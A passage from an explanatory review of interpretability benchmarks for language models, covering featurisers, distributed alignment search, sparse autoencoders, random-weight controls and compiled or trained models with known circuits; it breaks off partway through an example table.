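At each layer and token position, Llama's residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers, and no single one necessarily represents the carry. A featuriser converts the list into new coordinates, where a concept may be easier to isolate. The conversion must be reversible so that researchers can change a few coordinates, convert the result back and continue running the model. According to Arad and colleagues, a submission contains the trained featuriser, its inverse and the coordinates that represent the variable. It can also include code that chooses the token position for each prompt.

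The simplest option is to keep the raw dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation among activations as possible. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so MIB adds the error back after a swap. None of these options uses information about the concept.

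The researcher still has to choose which coordinates to swap, and MIB uses a learned mask for this. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the original value and 1 replaces it with the counterfactual one. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. A temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.01 during training, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 and leaves a definite set of coordinates to swap.

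Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates themselves. It starts from random perpendicular directions and adjusts them by gradient descent to match the same predictions, while the language model stays fixed. If the columns of Q are the learned directions, the swap changes the original activation h to

h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ is the counterfactual activation. Suppose h = (2, 1), h′ = (5, 0), and DAS has learned the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, h has the value 2 and h′ has the value 3. The swap therefore adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to h and gives (2.6, 1.8), which has the counterfactual's value along the learned direction and is otherwise unchanged.

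The researcher sets the number of directions in advance. MIB uses 16 for the carry, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for facts about cities, and half of them for the letter that answers a multiple-choice question.

As a baseline, MIB also swaps the whole activation, which involves no learning at all.

### Separating a position from a letter

For multiple choice, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the original options are lettered A to D and the fourth is correct, while the counterfactual's are lettered P, R, S and T and the second is correct. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should produce B, the second letter in the original prompt, while swapping in its answer letter should produce R. If the model still answers D, the swap failed. MIB averages over counterfactuals that change the position,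 the letters or both.

RAVEL tests a similar separation with questions about the continent, country and language of cities. If a researcher replaces Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. *HyperDAS* (2025) explains that the original benchmark scores these two requirements separately, measuring how often the target attribute changes successfully and how often the other attributes stay the same. MIB combines them by asking about the swapped attribute in half of the prompts. The two models tested on RAVEL, Llama and Gemma, reach 66.5% and 70.5% accuracy, below the circuit track's 75% cut-off, so the results cover only the cities they know.

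The table below gives IIA for Llama as a percentage, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The first column is the approximate score of a swap that never changes the model's answer, which follows from the design of the tests.

| Variable | No effect | DAS | Raw, masked | PCA, masked | SAE, masked | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, position | 33 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
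| Colour questions, letter | 0 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC-Easy, position | 33 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC-Easy, letter | 0 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| RAVEL, continent | 50 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | 50 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL, language | 50 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
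| Addition, carry | 25 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. Its most convincing success is locating the position of the correct option, because copying the counterfactual's final answer would score only about 33%, the same as changing nothing. DAS reaches 91% on the colour questions, so its directions apparently encode the position but not the letter. In Gemma, it isolates the position first at the token of the correct letter and then, in later layers, at the end of the prompt, an order that fits the proposed algorithm.

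The best-layer scores for the letter mean little, because replacing the whole activation at the end of the last layer is certain to succeed. The average is more useful there, but even a perfect method gets a low average if the concept is present in only a few layers.

On RAVEL, the scores are less impressive when compared with a baseline of 50%. DAS isolates the continent fairly well but scores only 64% for the country at its best layer. Swapping the whole activation does no better on average than doing nothing, because it also changes the attributes that should stay the same.

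IOI needs a different measure because the proposed algorithm predicts a logit difference instead of a word. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one for which name repeats and one for the position where that name first occurred. On their own prompts, Mueller and colleagues fitted the formula

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005P + 0.768T

P is 1 if the position signal matches the prompt and −1 if an intervention has reversed it, and T is defined the same way for the name signal. The formula predicts 2.82 without an intervention, 1.29 with the name signal reversed, and −1.19 with the position signal reversed.

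In GPT-2 Small, the only model tested, DAS had a mean squared error of 2.20 for the position signal and 2.08 for the name signal. The errors were 2.22 and 2.35 for masked raw dimensions, and 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the two signals can be separated. But an error of 2.08 means a typical miss of about 1.4 logits, which is almost as large as the 1.5 logits by which reversing the name signal is supposed to move the logit difference. Some of the error must come from the formula itself, because it predicts the same value for every unaltered sentence. Unless we know how much, we can't easily tell how well any of the methods separates the signals.

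### What the scores imply for sparse autoencoders

Many researchers use SAEs to look for interpretable concepts, so their poor results drew attention. Averaged over layers, masked SAE features score below masked raw dimensions for all eight variables in both Llama and Gemma. At the best layer, they lead by one point for three variables in Gemma. SAE features beat principal components on all six RAVEL averages, so Mueller and colleagues overstate the case when they describe SAE features as the worst option apart from the whole activation, except on multiple choice.

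The gap between SAEs and DAS is weak evidence against SAEs. DAS trains its directions on the target variable, using the same kind of swap that the test then scores, whereas MIB uses general-purpose SAEs that other researchers had already published. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. The main purpose of SAEs is also to suggest concepts that nobody has thought of yet, which DAS can't do.

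Supervision helps DAS mainly by specifying how the concept should affect the answer. Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained a similar subspace without correct answers in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. For multiple choice, they specified only the four possible letters and the rule that a swap should transfer the position, then took the expected answer from the model's probabilities. They report results on par with DAS on MIB. For the carry, however, someone still has to do the addition to write down the two possible sums.

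Comparing SAEs with raw dimensions is fairer because both use a mask trained on the same predictions. But there are far more SAE features than raw dimensions to select from, and the colour questions provide only about 300 training pairs. Mueller and colleagues also didn't search extensively for the best training settings. IIA doesn't measure how many coordinates a mask selects or whether a person could interpret them, so a mask that selects 500 meaningless raw dimensions can outscore one that selects three SAE features with clear meanings.

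Unsupervised features may do better with a newer method. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of activations into many regions and describes each activation by its region and its offset from that region's centre. With the same kind of mask, this method beat SAE features in all eight of the paper's comparisons and raw dimensions in five. For the continent in Gemma, it scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for SAE features and 84.2% for DAS. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was fitted to MIB's training prompts and its scores come from the validation set, while the other scores come from the MIB paper.

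MIB shows only that the published SAEs are no better a starting point than the raw dimensions when a researcher already knows which concept to look for and has examples to train a mask. It does not show that SAEs don't work in general.

The high DAS scores also need some caution. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS, which swaps only part of an activation, with swapping the whole activation on tasks where the expected answer is the counterfactual's own. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models. A part can have a larger effect than the whole when the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole activation moves the log odds by 3 and one part moves them by 5, the rest must move them by −2. DAS can find such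 a part because its training keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared.

IIA only records whether the answer changed as predicted, so this excess may or may not show up in it. At 8,800 of the places where DAS had the larger effect, its accuracy was also significantly higher, with a median of 33% compared with 16% for the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the whole-activation result alongside DAS. That comparison is less helpful on RAVEL, because replacing the whole activation is bound to disturb the other attributes.

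### A carry that turned out to be something else

MIB tests the carry in two-digit addition with two kinds of counterfactual. Some are random, such as 30 + 47 for 17 + 25. Others reverse the carry while keeping much of the sum the same, such as 11 + 71 for 17 + 75. For 17 + 75, the original answer is 92, and the algorithm predicts 82 when the carry is removed.

The second kind of pair can't be used to distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the counterfactual's answer, because the two always change together. For example, 11 + 71 equals 82, which is also the output the algorithm predicts when the carry is swapped. A swap that transfers the tens digit, or even the entire answer, would give the same result. This ambiguity applies to both DAS and the whole-activation swap, which appeared to find the carry in Llama's middle layers, at the last token of the prompt, when tested with these pairs.

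Random pairs can show whether the swapped features hold the tens digit or the carry. If they hold the tens digit, replacing the features from 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 72, because 30 + 47 is 77. If they hold the carry, the answer should be 32, because 30 + 47 has no carry. Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" on random pairs and conclude that the features probably represent the tens digit of the answer.

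This would not have been clear from the overall score alone. Features that held only the tens digit would succeed on every pair that reverses the carry and perhaps one in ten random pairs, for an average of about 55%, and DAS averages 54% in Llama. Its best layer reaches 65%, but features without the carry could also score that high, because leaving the answer unchanged is correct for half of the random pairs. Someone who saw only that 65% is well above the 25% for leaving every answer unchanged might reasonably conclude that DAS had partly located the carry variable.

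More flexible methods have not settled the question. Arad and colleagues describe how one team in the 2025 competition added a non-linear step to DAS. This raised the best score for the country in Llama from 64% to 79%, but the carry stayed at 65%. Any gain needs further checks, because a flexible enough featuriser can appear to find variables that a model doesn't have.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) got a high score for the carry in Llama, then showed why it was misleading. They kept the rotation that DAS learns and added a linear map that can stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. They attribute the high score to this map joining two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal computation.

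As a simplified example, suppose a coordinate a is 1 when the units digits produce a carry and −1 otherwise, but later layers don't use it. Another coordinate b is normally 0, and setting it to −2 lowers the answer by 10. The featuriser defines new coordinates p = a + b and q = a, and the researcher swaps p.

- For 17 + 25, a = 1 and b = 0, so p = 1 and q = 1.
- For 30 + 47, a = −1 and b = 0, so p = −1.
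- After the swap, p = −1 and q = 1. Converting back gives a = 1 and b = −2.

The model answers 32, as predicted, although it never uses a to work out the tens digit. The featuriser reads the carry from one direction and writes the effect into another. A plain rotation can also combine the two directions, but it would move b only to −1, which may be too little to change the answer. This could be why the richer map succeeded where ordinary DAS failed.

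The evidence in Llama fits this account. At layer 20, prompts with and without a carry differed along one direction, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. Removing both directions lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as removing two random directions. This small drop isn't conclusive on its own, because other parts of the model might compensate for the missing directions. Sutter and colleagues also found that the same kind of map could use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carrying procedure would do.

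### Absent, or stored in another form

Gemma's low accuracy on addition may explain why no method finds a carry variable in it, but Llama gets 96% right. Llama must somehow handle digits that add up to 10 or more, such as 7 + 5, but it doesn't need a separate variable that is 1 or 0 to do so.

Llama may never compute a carry and may instead add numbers as angles, like the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained. If a full turn represents 100, 17 is 17% of a turn and 25 is 25%. Adding the angles gives 42%, and the tens digit follows without checking whether the units exceed 9. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a representation of this kind in GPT-J, with repeating patterns of length 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds similar periodic features in Llama-3.1 8B, along with 28 neurons that write to them. That study used sums involving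 cyclic concepts such as the months of the year, so Llama may do ordinary addition differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether models follow a single procedure when they add numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one camp that attributes correct answers to a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that together usually produce the right number. The other camp cites attention heads that appear to route carries in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a separate carrying step in versions of Llama.

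The carry may also be present but mixed with other information. Suppose the model stores the sum of the units digits as a single quantity, which is 12 for 17 + 25 and 7 for 30 + 47. This quantity determines both the carry and the units digit of the answer. Replacing 12 with 7 while the model computes 17 + 25 would therefore give 37, whereas changing only the carry would give 32, and the test would count a failure. Separating the two would take a non-linear featuriser, because the carry depends on whether the sum exceeds 9. Mueller and colleagues likewise suggest that the carry may be stored non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues leave the same possibility open.

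The baselines may also have been applied in the wrong place, since they covered the residual stream at only two positions, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified largely independent groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. When interventions on one group created a carry, the results suggested that separate mechanisms handle carrying. Such a mechanism could operate at other positions, or spread the carry information over several of them.

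*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also tried a learned carry subspace without success, and cautions that this doesn't show that the network lacks carry information. The failures so far are evidence against a carry stored linearly, by itself, at the positions researchers have searched. To show that Llama has one, a method would need to succeed on random pairs, and removing the features it finds should damage addition much more often when there is a carry than when there isn't.

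## Testing methods on models that cannot do the task

Exposing the false carry in Llama required a close study of one layer. Researchers can catch many errors of this kind with less work by running the same method on a network that cannot have the mechanism, such as one with random weights. If the method gives a positive result there too, a positive result on the trained model is no evidence that the model has the mechanism.

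*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance. The paper shows the same effect in a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict the review's sentiment from them.

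Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations, but it doesn't help when an effect is far above chance in a trained network and just as large in a random one. This can easily happen because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A review containing "terrible" and one containing "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a method that learns from labelled examples can detect the difference even though the network doesn't use it.

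### Why a flexible featuriser can always succeed

The rotation that DAS learns is linear, but the theory behind it requires only that a featuriser be reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction to linear ones. They proved that if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that also solves it, there is a featuriser under which every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts. The swaps may use only values that some input would actually produce. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

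1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly any token.

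The proof builds a featuriser that works like an enormous lookup table:

1. It gives every activation new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the prompt. This is possible because there are more real numbers than prompts.
2. It reserves one coordinate for the variable. That coordinate identifies the prompt, so it also fixes the variable's value. The remaining coordinates still identify the prompt too.
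3. A swap joins the reserved coordinate from one prompt to the remaining coordinates from another. No prompt produces this combination naturally, so the featuriser can convert it back into any activation not already in use.
4. The featuriser converts it into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that one exists.

None of these steps depends on how the network computes its answers. Sutter and colleagues call the result "a form of extreme overfitting".

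The fifth assumption covers the case where nothing is swapped. Converting an activation into new coordinates and back leaves it unchanged, so the featuriser can't correct a network that gets an ordinary prompt wrong. But IIA includes only the runs with a swap, so a network could fail the task and still have an IIA of 100%. The theorem doesn't establish whether this happens, and Sutter and colleagues tested it experimentally.

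### Random language models that pass the IOI test

They used four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for IOI has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver was named second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, "Juana". Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi". Only the two names count as possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

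The featuriser was a small reversible neural network. Each layer splits the activation into two parts, computes an adjustment from one part and adds it to the other, then repeats this with the roles swapped. Subtracting the adjustments in reverse order recovers the original activation exactly. More layers allow a more complicated conversion, and the largest version had eight.

Sutter and colleagues kept the language model fixed. They swapped half of the new coordinates at the model's middle layer, compared its answer with the algorithm's, and adjusted the featuriser to bring the two closer. They made two passes through a million such swaps, then measured IIA on sentences not used in training.

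The featuriser reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the featuriser could also align the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models. These alignments were less accurate than those with the random versions of the same models. The researchers suspect that activations in the small models become too similar late in training, which makes the prompts harder to tell apart.

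The 410-million-parameter model starts to do the task at around training step 3,000. The eight-layer featuriser scored nearly perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. If that score showed that the model had the IOI algorithm, the model would have had it before seeing any text.

The featuriser can get this result by doing the work itself. Suppose the original prompt is the one about Juana and Kristi, and in the counterfactual Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something away:

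1. The random layers turn each prompt into a scrambled but distinctive activation.
2. The featuriser has learned to recognise from the second activation that the giver was named first, and stores this in the half that will be swapped. The comparison between names happens here, in the featuriser.
3. After the swap, the coordinates contain the names Juana and Kristi from one prompt and "giver named first" from the other. This is enough to work out that the answer should be "Kristi".
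4. The featuriser converts the coordinates into an activation that the later random layers turn into a higher logit for "Kristi" than for "Juana". It has learned which activations do this from its million training swaps.

The language model contributes only a different activation for each prompt and a fixed response to whatever activation it receives. The course of training fits this account. Only the featuriser was trained, and on the random 31-million-parameter model it made no progress between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps before its error suddenly dropped, a pattern that resembles grokking.

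### The non-linear featurisers in the shared task

The non-linear version of DAS that Hirlimann and colleagues entered in the 2025 competition raises the same problem. It has two variants. One passes the features through an MLP and then through tanh, a function that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler one, called "orthogonal", leaves out the MLP. The table gives the IIA percentages that Arad and colleagues report, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

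| Variable | DAS | tanh only | MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Qwen, position of the answer | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Qwen, letter of the answer | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

Both versions beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on average on questions about cities. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' results and conclude that "more controls are needed" to show that such a featuriser isolates the model's own concepts rather than learning the variable itself.

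The table gives some evidence that the featuriser isn't computing the answers itself. If it were, the MLP version should score higher, since an MLP can represent far more complicated functions, but the simpler version does about as well. The simpler version also failed to improve on DAS for the carry, where a featuriser that could invent variables might be expected to invent one. The MLP version's result for the carry would have been more informative, but it has no score there. Arad and colleagues also mention that the team used the MLP only during training. The featuriser that MIB scored may therefore be closer to an ordinary rotation than its name suggests, in which case the theorem is less of a concern. This evidence still doesn't replace a run on Llama with random weights, which the competition report doesn't include.

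### Controls for probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers had a similar argument in the 2010s about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. A high score might mean that the model represents parts of speech, or only that the probe learned them from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. They subtracted the accuracy on the random labels from the accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity. In an invented example, a large probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence that the model represents parts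 of speech. Sutter and colleagues note that *CausalGym* (2024) later applied this control to interventions.

A random-weight control asks the same question of a model with random weights, unlike a control task, which tests the trained model on a different question. Random-weight controls have raised problems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They made some copies by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, others by randomising everything except the trained embeddings, and others by using the weights from before training.

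To score a feature, the researchers had a language model describe what activates it, then use the description to pick out passages in which the right words were highlighted. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The test can detect a lack of structure, because scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. The scores therefore depend on words having consistent embeddings, which a random network preserves.

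The overlap is weaker in the smallest models, where SAE features from random weights scored noticeably lower than those from trained weights, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. In large models, Heap and colleagues could still separate trained from random weights by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. This spread grows from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while most features in random models continue to respond to one token or a handful. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs have found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

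Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and left the language model unchanged. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from random starting points, and trained the rest of the SAE on activations from Gemma-2 2B.

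| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts about entities (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These SAEs are not entirely random. The version that lets directions move allows each one to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for a substantial part of it to be learned. But the editing result still matters for MIB, which also uses RAVEL. Each SAE for Gemma has 73,728 features, and when a researcher selects the useful ones using labelled examples, much of the score may come from that selection.

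Random-weight controls can also support a finding. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and uses non-linear probes to predict what is on each square from the network's activations. At the seventh layer, the probe's error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on a randomised one. Making the probe non-linear barely helped on the randomised network, so the probe could not compute the board state by itself, and the difference of 24.5 points must come from training.

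### Possible remedies

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear featurisers, and their own results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear featuriser's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end. They also trained small networks to follow one of two known algorithms for a logic problem. With a linear featuriser, the algorithm the network used scored perfectly, while the other scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which algorithm the network had been trained to follow. With a non-linear featuriser, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly.

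The restriction to linear featurisers assumes that models store the relevant concepts linearly. Where they don't, a linear featuriser will miss the mechanism. There is evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. The linear featuriser's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the featuriser was also learning part of the task, and the false carry in *Parasite Features* came from a featuriser made of linear steps. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear featurisers for IOI but admit that they can't justify this formally. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

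*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes taking the restrictions from linguistics. A rule of grammar or pronunciation specifies in advance which variables should exist and what should happen when one of them changes, so an experiment can prove it wrong. This approach assumes that language models use variables similar to those linguists use, and it offers no guidance on tasks such as addition.

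Testing on unfamiliar names is a more direct way to catch memorisation. The main IOI experiment tested on new sentences that reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear featuriser failed on the random 410-million-parameter model and remained perfect on the trained one. The 100% result for random models therefore depends on familiar names, and this difference is the paper's best evidence that trained and random models can be told apart.

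This kind of test relies on the featuriser being unable to learn a rule that carries over to new cases. That seems to hold on IOI, perhaps because the random embeddings of different names have nothing in common. It fails on another task that Sutter and colleagues used, where the model must decide whether two pairs both contain equal vectors or both contain unequal ones. The vectors were randomly generated for both training and testing, yet their most flexible featuriser reached over 80% IIA on small random networks, where guessing would give 50%. A featuriser can learn a general way to compare vectors that also works on new ones.

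A third remedy is to publish the random network's score beside the trained network's. If the trained network beats 19 networks with different random weights, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. With the eight-layer featuriser on IOI, both scores are 100%, so this method can't detect whether the trained model has the mechanism.

The gap between the trained and random networks is meaningful only if the score has the same baseline in both, and several commonly used scores don't. Faithfulness is unreliable in a random network because its denominator is close to zero, so a circuit's raw effects are a better comparison. Heap and colleagues found the same problem with a score that measures how well a model still predicts text when an SAE's output replaces its activations. A random model predicts badly with or without the replacement. MIB keeps only the prompts a model answers correctly,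 which would leave almost none for a random Llama. A researcher would have to drop this filter, and a swap that does nothing would then score about 0% on RAVEL instead of 50%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a test against random weights "a low bar" and lists several alternatives to randomising the whole network. Randomising a single block can show whether an effect depends on what that block learned. A partly trained checkpoint is a more demanding comparison, because it has already learned much about language. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, comparing it with a checkpoint from just before step 3,000 would show whether a method's score rises when the model becomes able to do IOI.

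### Why the model's performance still has to be checked

A random-weight control tests the method, unlike a performance check, which only tests whether the model has the behaviour. The trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model does IOI well enough to pass any reasonable accuracy cut-off, but the eight-layer featuriser's score on it is still worthless as evidence. The model's accuracy can't reveal this because the fault is in the featuriser.

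GPT-2 Small does no better than guessing on MIB's multiple-choice questions, but it has learned a lot about English, including the names of colours. A method could easily find clearer colour features in GPT-2 Small than in a copy with random weights, and so pass the control. This would be good evidence that training had produced those features, but not that the model has a circuit for answering the questions, because it can't answer them.

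A trained model that fails the task is also a useful control. The two smallest Pythia models have learned English but not IOI, so if a method finds the IOI algorithm in them, its result can't depend on the ability it is meant to explain. This result is harder to interpret than one from random weights, though, because a failing model may have part of the mechanism, and the method could have correctly found it. The network that learned modular addition, for example, had part of its mechanism long before its accuracy rose.

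A model may perform a task perfectly and clearly beat its random copies without using the mechanism in question. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on pictures of three coloured digits, where the ink colour varied with the size of the number. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, the same rate as for labels based on colour alone. A claim that these networks recognise digits by shape would pass the accuracy check, and only edits that separate shape from colour could show that it was wrong.

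## Testing methods where the true circuit is known

A random-weight control shows whether a method reports a mechanism in a model that cannot have one. The opposite check shows whether the method finds a circuit that researchers have built into a model. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model, so researchers have to make models for this check.

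### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Operations on a single position become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

Their main example computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", the same task as the tiny model that Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

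1. Draw the program as a graph, in which the characters determine a variable for "is this an x?", and that variable determines the fraction.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately, here into one MLP and one attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers in an order that respects the graph.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
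6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the "is this an x?" variable, and one holds the answer. Tracr's layers always alternate between attention and MLPs, so this model also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing. A good discovery method should leave both out of the circuit.

Compiled models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained models seem to store many features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model still worked with six dimensions. A compressed model for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's.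 It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly, so the researchers had lost the known answer they wanted to test against.

### Training a model to follow an algorithm

A second approach starts with an ordinary network and trains it to follow a chosen algorithm. It uses the interchange interventions from MIB's concept track, but the researcher adjusts the network instead of a featuriser. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes two hidden values,

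h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The algorithm says that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. To test this, take (false, true) as the original input and replace h₁ with its value from (true, false). The algorithm now has two true values and predicts "true", but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". It fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25% even though its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

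Interchange intervention training uses the algorithm's prediction as the target output for the swapped run and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. In this example, one update raises the score to 100%.

This training can still leave parts of the computation outside the intended circuit. For example, if the algorithm is 3x + 2, one component might compute it exactly while two others add x and −x. Swapping the first component always gives the right result, because the other two cancel. Swapping either of those alone changes the output, so both are part of the circuit the model actually uses.

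Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore added a penalty, the strictness loss:

sum over pairs of prompts (b, s) of Loss(y_b, M(b, V ← s))

Here V is a component outside the intended circuit, M(b, V ← s) is the model's output on prompt b when V takes its value from prompt s, and y_b is the correct answer to b. The penalty is small only if swapping V leaves the answer correct. A third loss keeps the model accurate without any swaps.

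InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained this way, 85 on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of IOI. Their weights look much more like those of conventionally trained models than Tracr's do. Ablating components outside the circuit has little effect when their activations are replaced with averages or with values from other prompts, but zeroing them does have an effect. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", though it may also reflect the unreliability of zero ablation. The strictness loss offers a specific reason for the effect, because it allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant on every prompt, and zeroing the component removes that constant. The built-in circuit is therefore only known to be correct for ablations that preserve such constants.

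Mueller and colleagues used this method to build MIB's fifth model. It has 6 layers with 4 attention heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Training took 70 hours on one high-end GPU. The model's algorithm keeps only the three central steps of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small (duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover). It omits the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score.

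### Scoring a method against known edges

When the correct edges are known, a researcher can check directly whether a method scores them higher than the rest. MIB measures this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of circuit edges the method finds against the share of other edges it wrongly includes, as the score needed for inclusion falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, with ties counting as half.

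Suppose a model has five edges:

| Edge | In the circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | No | 0.6 |
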